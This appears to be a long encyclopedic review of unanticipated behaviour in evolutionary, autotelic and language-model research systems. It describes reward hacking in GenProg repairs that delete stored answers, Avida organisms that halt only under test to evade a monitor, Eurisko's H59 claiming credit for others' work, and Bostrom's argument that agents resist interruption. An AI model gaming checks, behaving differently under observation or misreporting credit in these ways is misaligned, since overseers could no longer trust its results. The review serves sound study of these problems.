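# Unanticipated behavior in open-ended, evolutionary and self-directed research systems

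## Means, ends and the systems in which surprises have been recorded

In open-ended and evolutionary computing, unanticipated behavior is behavior that a system's builders did not expect when they set it running. These systems search for results rather than compute a known answer. They include programs that evolve by copying and mutation, learning agents that set their own goals and, since about 2024, language-model systems that plan and run experiments. Artificial life researchers have long traded stories of such behavior. AI safety researchers are now interested in them too, because designers try to control a system largely through the goal they give it, and that works only as far as they can foresee how the system will pursue it.

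In a simple case from 1994, Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one on its average speed over the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

Sims failed to foresee a means, the behavior by which a system brings about an end. An end is whatever a system's behavior is selected, rewarded or instructed to bring about, and here it remained speed over the ground, as Sims had written it. A designer may also fail to foresee an intermediate goal, which a system adopts because it serves another goal, or a final end, which a system pursues for its own sake. These three kinds of surprise call for different remedies. Sims could repair his experiment by changing when the scoring began,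 but that kind of repair would do little about a system that had come to pursue something else.

In an evolutionary system, "end" is shorthand for what selection favored. Evolution lacks foresight and intention, as Lehman and colleagues note, and speed was an end only in the sense that faster bodies left more offspring. There is also no reason to credit the creatures with intermediate goals, since they had simple neural controllers that turned sensations into torque at the joints. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns against describing a vending machine as "thinking" about somebody's hot chocolate, and the warning applies to many retellings of these cases.

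### Intermediate goals and final ends

Philosophers and AI researchers often distinguish between instrumental and terminal goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an instrumental goal as valuable for what it achieves and a terminal goal as an end in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that has seen only her choice cannot tell which is true. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often, but if she wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

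Intermediate goals can be surprising and still follow from an ordinary instruction. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to adopt some of the same intermediate ones. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive until then, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. So a system that resists interruption has not necessarily acquired a new final goal. By the same reasoning, capable agents would tend to keep their final goals, since an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will deal with it. His argument concerns hypothetical agents that reason very well about how to achieve their goals, so it is weaker evidence about existing software.

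An agent might acquire a new final end through its reward, as Marklund and colleagues illustrate in a model with three states. The agent starts in a common state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It then passes through a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1, and reaches a goal, which gives a large reward M, before returning to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward, so the agent should keep moving. Suppose, however, that the written reward gives the stepping stone M/20 because it leads to something good. An agent that stays on the stepping stone then collects M/20 every turn, while an agent that goes on to the goal collects M once and then has to wait. If the wait is long enough, staying scores better under the written reward, even though it averages −1 a turn by the designer's true standard, the worst average possible in the model.

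The general form is a written reward that mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state, where V measures the rewards expected after that state: (1 − β)r + βV, up to a change of scale. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing β above zero produces the bad outcome once M is large enough and the wait long enough. They prove this only for this example, but expect the problem to be wider. Mixing also arises easily. Designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, and systems learn rewards from people's choices, which reflect what those people expect to happen later.

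The agent in this model still does what its reward encourages, however, and the mistake is in the reward the designer wrote. A stronger finding would be a system that came to pursue, for its own sake, something its reward, selection or instructions had never singled out. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the usual analogy from biology, that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans pursue proxies such as sugar that once improved it.

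It is hard to establish that a system has a new final end, because the same behavior usually fits several goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates this with a tennis player who may want to win the match, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. A run of quick wins fits both goals. Looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, since the researcher must still interpret its internal states. One striking action is therefore poor evidence of a new final end. Better evidence would come from situations in which the original end and the supposed new one call for different actions.

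### Surprise, and why the code does not prevent it

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise in this sense depends on what the experimenter expected, so it does not show what a system was pursuing, or whether it was pursuing anything.

A program can surprise its own author even though it is a list of unambiguous instructions. A well-known result in theoretical computer science is that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. Sims's code contained rules for physics, mutation and copying, and a formula for speed. It did not describe a tall body that topples, which emerged only as those rules interacted over many generations. The result looks obvious afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for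 hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened.

Many of the surprises come from how a system is scored. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people or programs optimize it directly. In machine learning, this problem is called reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might therefore push things under the table. The robot would have found an unforeseen means to the end its reward specified, but that end was a poor statement of what its owner wanted.

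Unforeseen means can also be welcome. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a shoulder hit on the fifth line against the champion Lee Sedol, although Go players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Dharna and colleagues attribute both discoveries like this and reward hacking to the same process of optimization, which makes it difficult to suppress reward hacking and keep the discoveries.

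### From a written score to no target at all

Designers decide more in advance in some of these systems than in others. They specify the goal most fully in evolution with a fitness function. The computer copies candidate designs with random changes, the fitness function scores each one, and the higher-scoring designs get more offspring. A researcher who wants a legged robot to walk might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a breeder mating the fastest horses.

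In evolution by replication alone, the researcher does not define a score. Small programs compete for the processor time or memory they need to copy themselves, and those that do so more successfully become more common. The end, in the shorthand sense, is to leave copies, which follows from the set-up without anyone stating it. The researcher still chooses the programming language, the resources and the mutation rate. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution, so they are less likely to count an odd result as a failure.

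Novelty search scores candidates by how much they differ from those seen before, whether or not they make progress on a task. For the walking robot, a researcher might record where each controller makes the robot stop and favor controllers that stop somewhere new. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behavior, such as the fastest walker for each pattern of leg use. Neither method has a single target, but a human must still decide what counts as different. If the researcher records only the stopping point, an original way of walking to a familiar spot gets no credit for novelty. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes novelty from diversity. A single outcome is novel if it differs from the known ones, whereas a collection of outcomes is diverse if it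 covers the space of possibilities well.

Open-ended search has no final target and is meant to keep producing new kinds of result. Novelty search and quality-diversity search are common tools for it. Sheth and colleagues use a formal definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, in which an observer watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. The first condition is novelty: if the observer stops learning at some point, then for any later product there is a still later one that the observer will find harder to predict. The second is learnability: an observer who has seen a longer history predicts later products better. Television static fails the second condition because watching more of it doesn't improve the observer's predictions.

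Researchers have not settled on this definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) maintains that the field still lacks a rigorous one, and proposes asking whether an agent must keep acquiring information, at a rate that does not shrink to zero, to keep improving. The definition that Sheth and colleagues use, however, requires an open-ended system to keep surprising a fixed observer, so a long list of surprises from such a system does not in itself show that anything went wrong.

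### Agents that set their own goals

Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generate their own goals and learn to reach them. The idea came from developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn, and the first such agents used population-based algorithms. Researchers later built versions with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer normally supplies one reward function, but in the survey by Colas and colleagues, an autotelic agent has many. Each goal is a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. If z gives the coordinates where a block should be, R might return 1 when the block lies within a small distance of them and 0 otherwise. If z is a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one",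 R is a classifier that determines whether the scene fits the sentence. An agent's goal space is the set of goals it can set itself.

The agent observes its situation, samples a description z from the goal space and acts under a policy that also takes z as input. It stores what happened, scores the episode with R and adjusts the policy. It can also rescore the episode against other goals, so that a failed attempt at one goal serves as practice for another. Some agents also revise the descriptions, the tests and the sampling rule. Sampling need not be random. *MAGELLAN* (2025), for example, describes a language-model agent that picks goals in proportion to its estimated learning progress on them, so that it spends less time on goals it has mastered or cannot yet get better at. Simpler curiosity methods reward the agent for encountering things it predicts badly, and the agent does not represent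 a goal at all.

Colas and colleagues apply the word "autotelic" to any architecture in which the agent selects its goals, even if the designers wrote every goal description and every test. They show that Agent57, a game-playing program, counts as autotelic if one treats the mechanism that picks its mixture of rewards as part of the agent. The word can therefore suggest more freedom than an agent has, and the contents of its goal space and who wrote them are a better guide.

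Goal invention means setting a goal that lies outside any goal space the designer specified. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE that comes close. The agent lives in a simple two-dimensional world where it can move, grasp objects and grow plants and animals, and the designers wrote a grammar that yields 256 achievable goals. A simulated companion describes what the agent has just done, and the agent recombines these descriptions into new goals. After meeting "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats the two verbs as interchangeable and turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". That goal is new to the agent, but it fits the designers' grammar, so an agent that sampled from the 256 goals could also have drawn it. The same substitution rule also yields "grow red lamp",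 which is outside the grammar but can't be achieved because lamps do not grow in this world.

Even the lamp is a modest invention, because the designers wrote the substitution rule and could list every goal it can produce. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, went further with LMA3, which has no list of goals and no grammar. The agent acts in a kitchen described in text. ChatGPT proposes goals and breaks them into steps the agent has already mastered, describes what the agent achieved, and judges whether it reached a given goal. Both halves of the pair (z, R) therefore come from a language model. Colas and colleagues call the resulting set of goals "virtually unbounded", since it includes whatever language can express. The agent's abilities are much narrower, since it takes 25 steps an episode, chosen from 143 possible actions.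 A model's judgment also serves as the test of success, and the designers did not write that judgment and cannot check it line by line. *HERAKLES* (2025) draws a similar line among later systems, distinguishing those that generate new goals together with their rewards from those that set priorities within a ready-made set.

### Language-model agents and research agents

A system that is free to set any goal may still choose from a narrow range in practice. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) equipped a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with file tools and persistent memory, and instructed it to propose its own task whenever the user supplied none. Over repeated unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers, all stock exercises in its training data. Nachkov and colleagues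 argue that no system is open-ended in an absolute sense, because its implementation and prompt always constrain the goals it sets. Their observations are informal and concern one small model, so a larger one might well choose more interesting tasks.

Another complication in that experiment is that the prompt asked for self-made tasks, so an agent that set itself a goal was still following an instruction. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) therefore does not prompt its agent, Eko, to generate tasks, experiment or play. The researchers observe whether Eko does so anyway, in a simulated world that did not exist when the underlying model was trained.

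Research agents are language-model systems that choose, run and report experiments with little human direction. Their designers typically state the end in a few sentences of instructions and supply an evaluator, which is the program, model or person that scores what the system produces, but they specify very little about the means. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do whatever the computer's permissions allow, including rewriting the code that limits it, unless someone has locked the relevant files. Such an agent also writes out plans, so its logs may state an intermediate goal in plain words, which was not possible with Sims's creatures. Those words may not describe what actually drives the behavior.

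## Digital evolution, with and without a score set by the designer

Evolved programs leave no written plans, so researchers have to reconstruct what happened from the score, the code and the behavior, and they have often done so in some detail. If a designer wrote a fitness function, researchers can compare what it measured with what the designer wanted, and see which change made the two match. It is less clear what would count as a departure from the designer's goal when programs merely compete to copy themselves, because there is no written score.

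### Sims's creatures and the limits of a repaired score

Sims tested each walking creature for only ten simulated seconds. He wanted movement that a creature could sustain, but in so short a trial a tall body could earn a high score by falling over once. Some bodies also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further, as Lehman and colleagues report.

Sims still scored creatures by speed, but before measuring it he ran the simulation without friction or joint forces until the creature's center of mass had sunk to a stable height. Tall creatures fell over during this step, so they could not gain speed by falling once the measurement began. He then evolved creatures that crawled, hopped, shuffled and moved like inchworms, typically from populations of 300 over 50 to 100 generations.

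Sims took a similar precaution with swimmers, giving more weight to speeds late in the trial so that a single push at the start would not score well. But some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator calculated motion in small steps using Euler integration, a simple method whose errors can build up when parts move quickly. Those errors gave the swimmers energy that real physics would not allow. A bug in the collision code also let some jumpers shoot into the air when two corners of their own bodies touched in a certain way. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers viewers a reel of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

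Sims had to correct the simulated physics to stop the twitching, because a twitching body would get nowhere in real water. A better formula for speed would not have helped. The problem with the towers was what Sims measured, since a tall block topples in the real world too.

A repaired score can also have a loophole. Peter Krcah, who bred jumping creatures in a different simulator, first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower, whose center of gravity started high. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some of the new creatures seemed to jump almost ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long pole with a few large blocks at the top kick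 its foot off the ground and topple head first. The foot swung high into the air while the rest of the body fell.

William Punch had a similar experience with physicists looking for a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. Their energy model served as the fitness function, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

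Krcah's numbers looked like success until he watched the creatures, and Punch's colleagues knew enough physics to reject their results immediately. Both repairs failed because the search found another exploit after the researchers fixed the one they had seen, not because the researchers were careless.

These exploits do not depend on one piece of software. Sims used a large parallel computer, the Connection Machine, but Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe several researchers who reproduced his results on standard PCs. Those reproductions concern evolved bodies and controllers in general, so Krcah's towers are a closer check on the falling creatures. Krcah used different software and a different score, and still got bodies that benefited from being tall.

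### Program repair judged by tests

GenProg, which Westley Weimer and three colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves fixes for faulty software. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which exposes the fault. GenProg makes variants by deleting, copying and rearranging pieces of the program's own code. It scores each variant by the number of tests it passes, and higher-scoring variants tend to have more offspring. The search succeeds when a variant passes all the tests, which does not guarantee that the program works as the user wants.

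Weimer (2013) described one of GenProg's first repairs in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. A small web server called nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The researchers had five tests, which covered such things as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST function, and the server still passed the tests. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

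MIT Lincoln Laboratory got a similar result with a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. According to Weimer, more tests led to a better repair here too.

In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One variant had deleted the stored files when it ran, and the comparison then gave a perfect score to that variant and to the others in the population. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a program could delete those files too. The researchers needed either to put the files out of the program's reach or to make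 the comparison fail when a file was missing.

A third exploit got around a limit on processor time. The researchers had set the limit to stop programs that ran forever, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. Lehman and colleagues do not say which repair fixed which exploit, but they report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior eventually worked in all these cases.

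Weimer concluded from such failures that researchers should ask, before using a test for program repair, whether an empty program, one that never stops, or one that always crashes could pass it. A crash had counted as a pass with PHP, a programming language, because PHP's test software and GenProg's had different ways of reading the number that a finished program returns to the operating system.

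Some of GenProg's other products were probably accidents. Weimer lists programs that shut down the command shell that had started them, programs that sent developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam, and programs that used up memory until Linux shut down GenProg itself. A variant could hardly raise its score by shutting down the system that was scoring it. Random changes to code have many effects, and selection favors only some of them. No change to the fitness function would reliably prevent the other effects, so Weimer treats them as a matter for sandboxing, the practice of running untrusted code where it can do little damage.

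Better tests also have a limit. In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators point out that any set of tests specifies only part of what a program should do, and that one can always write a program that meets the partial specification and fails the full one. Researchers now check repairs against separate tests the repair system has not seen, randomly generated inputs, and a human programmer's correction. Tests remain the standard guide, and researchers also use them to judge repairs by language models.

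A repair that removes a function can be an exploit or an acceptable solution, depending on who wants the program and for what. Le Goues and colleagues recall an experiment with a web server that had a security hole in a PHP function for replacing text. One kind of GenProg repair closed the hole but also disabled the replacement of single characters. When they replayed 130,000 old web requests and 12,000 old PHP requests, the share of PHP requests that got a different answer, even by one byte, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An operator under attack at night, with no programmer available, might gladly accept that repair.

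### A circuit that picked up a radio signal

Sims's twitching swimmers depended on simulation errors, but a physical experiment has surroundings that a designer may forget. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into chips, and Layzell wanted to do without them. He used an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and tested every circuit physically.

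Networks of transistors are very unlikely to oscillate by chance. In early trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward a strong output as well, even if it was only noise. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the resulting score, which for frequencies above 60 hertz is

F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

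Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25,000 hertz and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness, because it equals 1 when the frequency doesn't change. The last bracket rewards closeness to the target. At or below 60 hertz, the score is just a, so that a circuit could not get credit for the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply. The equipment took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, so the score covered only 2 milliseconds of each circuit's output, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

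In 10 of 20 runs, Layzell got oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some circuits, however, scored well even though an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks could serve as an aerial because they led to an open switch with a very high resistance. In many of the circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close, and fell again if the person was earthed. This supports the claim that the circuits were sensitive enough to act as receivers, though it is still an inference that the radio waves came from the computers.

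The term that Layzell had added to get the search started also rewarded the amplifying circuits. Removing it would have brought back networks that never oscillate. Sampling for longer might have exposed the unsteady signal, and a shielded room would have blocked it, but Bird and Layzell describe no fix. They regarded the circuit as a discovery because the search had produced a sensor that nobody had designed. By their account, the only earlier example was an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask grew from iron threads in 1958.

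The successful oscillators also had hidden dependencies. One type stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical circuit with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. These circuits legitimately met the written score, but engineers usually need an oscillator that also works in other surroundings.

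Bird and Layzell argue that nobody could have obtained such a sensor in simulation. The programmer of a simulation decides which features of the world can affect the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the radio waves from a computer on the next desk. Sims's swimmers show that a simulation may contain possibilities its programmer did not intend. Still, its code limits what evolution can exploit in a way that a physical laboratory does not, and it is much easier to check that code for errors than to check a room for every source of interference.

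### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to do without a fitness function. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objects that organisms in most evolutionary simulations "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", and concludes that selection without this freedom can never be as creative as natural selection. Part of his aim was to get structures and processes that he had not thought of in advance.

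Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, himself. It was 80 instructions long, so the memory had room for at most 750 copies. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. Programs compete for processor time and memory.

The ancestor copies itself in a fixed sequence. It finds its own beginning and end, obtains a free block of memory for a daughter, copies its instructions into the block and then divides. The daughter then runs independently, and the mother, as Ray (1995) describes it, starts on the next daughter without measuring itself again. Copying occasionally introduces random changes, and the processors sometimes make errors, so some daughters differ from their mothers.

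When the memory fills up, a part of the system called the reaper removes programs, usually older ones. "Without the reaper, the creatures would live forever", Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication. A program therefore leaves descendants only if it copies itself before the reaper removes it.

An earlier experiment with self-copying programs had failed because the programs copied code into one another until no proper self-replicators survived. Ray prevented this by giving each program a block of memory that only it could write to, though other programs could run the code there.

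He also changed how programs refer to code. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction contains the exact numerical address of its destination, and a small mutation is likely to break the jump. In Tierra, a short pattern of inactive instructions follows the jump. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern (1110 for 0001, for instance), and execution continues from there. The ancestor uses 48 of its 80 instructions for these patterns, in groups of four, to mark places such as its beginning, its end and the start of its copying procedure. The search can continue past the edge of the program's own block, which made parasites possible.

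A parasite is a program that has lost its copying procedure but still contains the instruction to run it. When its processor reaches that instruction, it searches for a matching pattern, finds none in the parasite's own code, and continues into neighboring memory. If a complete program lies close enough, the processor runs the copying procedure there and produces another parasite. The typical parasite was 45 instructions long, compared with 80 for its host. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

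Programs that resisted parasites then became more common, and parasites evolved that could get around the resistance. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* also describes hyper-parasites, which used parasites to reproduce. A parasite's processor runs instructions that belong to another program, and a hyper-parasite's instructions make that processor copy the hyper-parasite instead, which gives it extra processor time. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform populations that followed, some programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheats evolved that invaded the groups.

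Complete self-replicators also changed. The smallest had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some programs evolved a technique that human programmers call unrolling the loop, in which a program does more work on each pass through a repeated section and so spends less time on the repetition itself. Other programs grew longer, and according to *Messenger*, the largest had more than 23,000 instructions.

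Ray had chosen the instruction set, the memory rules and the reaper, all of which shaped these results. He had also restricted the programs to a simulated computer. He considered it unwise to evolve self-copying programs in the machine code of real computers, because natural selection might produce viruses or worms that kept changing and were difficult to eradicate. On the real machine, Tierra's programs were only data, so they could not spread to other computers as a virus does, even though Ray could not predict what would evolve.

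### Whether parasites had a new end

Ray's language suggests that parasites had acquired a new goal. He writes that freely evolving creatures will find ways to exploit one another, along with "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". The parasites' goal was new if a goal is whatever selection favors at a given moment. In a population of ancestors, a program did well if it copied its own code quickly. A parasite also needs a suitable host nearby, and a host does better if other programs' processors cannot use its code. Selection had begun to favor traits that concerned other programs, although Ray had not rewarded these traits and they would have had no value in the first few generations.

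On the other reading, parasitism was a new way to replicate. Traits such as parasitism and resistance to parasites spread because programs that had them left more copies. A parasite needs fewer resources to copy itself because it uses another program's copying procedure instead of carrying its own.

The second reading is better, because the first would make almost any successful trait an end. Selection favored tall bodies in Sims's experiment, but only because height produced speed, so it would be odd to say that the creatures' end had changed from speed to height. Parasitism in Tierra likewise lasted only while it helped programs replicate. Once hyper-parasites were common, running another program's code no longer helped a parasite leave copies, and parasites died out.

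Ray's phrase is still a useful warning to designers. He knew from the beginning that programs that copied themselves would persist, but not which traits would help them do so. That depended on which other programs were present, and it changed as they evolved. A researcher may know the goal of such a system exactly and still be unable to predict its behavior.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

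In Avida, another system of self-replicating programs, organisms that perform tasks run their code faster and therefore replicate faster. Charles Ofria was using these organisms to study evolution at high mutation rates, where an organism can benefit either by performing tasks or by becoming robust, so that fewer mutations harm it. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he needed to prevent mutations from increasing the rate of replication.

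Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others. He expected replication rates to stop rising, and they stayed constant at first, but later they began to rise again.

After some confusion, Ofria found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate normally otherwise. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal that plays dead in front of a predator.

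Mutations had linked halting to a particular set of inputs, and organisms with that link survived Ofria's test, which eliminated others. They did not need to know about the test. The rule also compared each mutant only with its parent. If both scored zero under test, the offspring did not count as faster, however quickly it replicated elsewhere. A lineage that halted under test could therefore keep improving undetected.

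Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal environment, so organisms could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. Organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test and could then use the task to replicate faster.

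A simple model, offered as an illustration and not as a description of Avida's actual dynamics, makes it clear why this pays. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability q on each occasion. It fails the test if it performs the task there, so it passes with probability 1 − q. If it passes, its gain in the normal environment is proportional to q. Its expected gain is then proportional to

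q(1 − q).

An organism that always performs the task (q = 1) never passes the test, and one that never performs it (q = 0) gains nothing. The slope of the expected gain is 1 − 2q, which is zero at q = 1/2, where the gain reaches its maximum of 1/4. An organism that could recognize the test would gain 1, by halting during the test and performing the task everywhere else. In the model, random inputs reduce the benefit of evading the test by three quarters but do not remove it.

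Each added test would reduce the benefit further, but never to zero. If an organism must pass n independent tests, its expected gain is proportional to q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is greatest at q = 1/(n + 1). With four tests, the best organism performs the task a fifth of the time, and its expected gain is about 0.08.

Randomization had been enough in a similar case. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so some of the best networks ignored almost everything they sensed and ate every second object. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomized the order. In Ofria's experiment, randomization left a second strategy, because an organism that behaved randomly would sometimes pass the test by luck.

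Ofria finally stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer avoid elimination by halting in an isolated environment or by performing a task only some of the time, because the system now directly monitored the replication Ofria wanted to control.

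Success for the organisms had always meant replicating. Ofria's test was an obstacle to that, and playing dead was a way around it that he had not foreseen. Copying, mutation and a badly designed test can lead programs that intend nothing to behave differently under test than elsewhere, so such a difference is not enough to show that a system intends to deceive anyone.

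## Eurisko, a program that chose its own research tasks

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976, kept a ranked list of research tasks, worked on the highest-rated one and used the results to propose more. Unlike the evolved programs, it recorded the reasons for each task and the name of the rule that had produced each new idea, so Lenat could read why it was doing something. He also let its rules change one another and the program's own code. One of the first new rules got an almost perfect rating by getting itself credited with other rules' work.

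### From AM to Eurisko

Lenat's earlier program Beings had written one particular piece of software perfectly but could do nothing else. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat blamed this on giving the program a specific target, which had made the task too easy. He therefore gave his next program, AM (the Automated Mathematician), no theorem to prove. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to try a more general version if examples were rare.

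AM built addition from the union of sets, and multiplication from addition. A heuristic that favored inverses led from multiplication to divisors, and one that favored extreme cases led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began producing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly for numbers. Adding a few new ones helped only slightly, so he decided to build a program that could develop its own.

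Lenat described the result in *EURISKO* (1983). The program stores each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for an energy gun, a weapon in a game, has slots for what kind of thing it is, how it attacks, who created the record, and its Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics are frames too, with slots for their conditions and actions, so a heuristic that modifies concepts can also modify heuristics. *The Nature of Heuristics*, a 1981 report, explains that this was practical because a program can study how well its heuristics work by recording its own behavior, whereas it can't carry out experiments in molecular biology.

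Eurisko selects a topic, such as games or number theory, which has its own agenda of tasks. It re-evaluates the reasons for the top task, and if the task's rating drops below that of the next one, it puts the task back and repeats the process with the new top task. It then gathers the heuristics that might help and runs those whose conditions hold, within limits on time and memory. Afterwards it records what they produced and the resources they used. If a task fails, Eurisko usually returns it to the agenda along with new tasks that might enable it to succeed. Lenat designed the program to create these intermediate goals.

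In one run, a rule led Eurisko to generalize a heuristic called H12 because H12 had often been successful. Eurisko used another rule to do this, replacing AND with OR in H12's conditions. The new version appeared potentially relevant much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, tracked how they performed, and eventually kept that one and a variant of another.

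### The heuristic that credited itself

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first could not see what made it so valuable. He then found that whenever another rule made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson describes it slightly differently, as a rule that searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their "My Creator" slots.

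This raised H59's rating because Eurisko rated heuristics partly by what they had produced, and relied on the recorded names to identify which heuristic had produced what. Lenat does not give a formula, but suppose, as a simplified example, that three heuristics make ten valuable conjectures between them, and each heuristic's rating depends on the number of valuable conjectures that carry its name. If H59 adds its name to all ten, it scores higher than any of the heuristics that made them. H59 also added its name only to conjectures that already had high Worth. Eurisko lowered the ratings of frames that led nowhere, so a rule that added its name to every conjecture would probably have had its own rating lowered for the failures.

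A high rating could also reinforce itself. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with higher Worth when selecting which to run. H59 would therefore have had more chances to run and add its name to conjectures.

Lenat could have added a check on which rule had really made each conjecture, but the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered the check too. He found this kind of exploit particularly hard to prevent, and eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. The GenProg variant that deleted the stored answers needed a similar fix.

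H59 achieved a high recorded Worth in an unforeseen way, and is a clear case of reward hacking. It was only a rule that Eurisko had generated and then rated highly. Johnson writes that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat", but the episode can be explained without assuming that H59 represented Worth as a goal. The only evidence is Lenat's own one-paragraph account, which includes neither the rule's code nor a history of its ratings.

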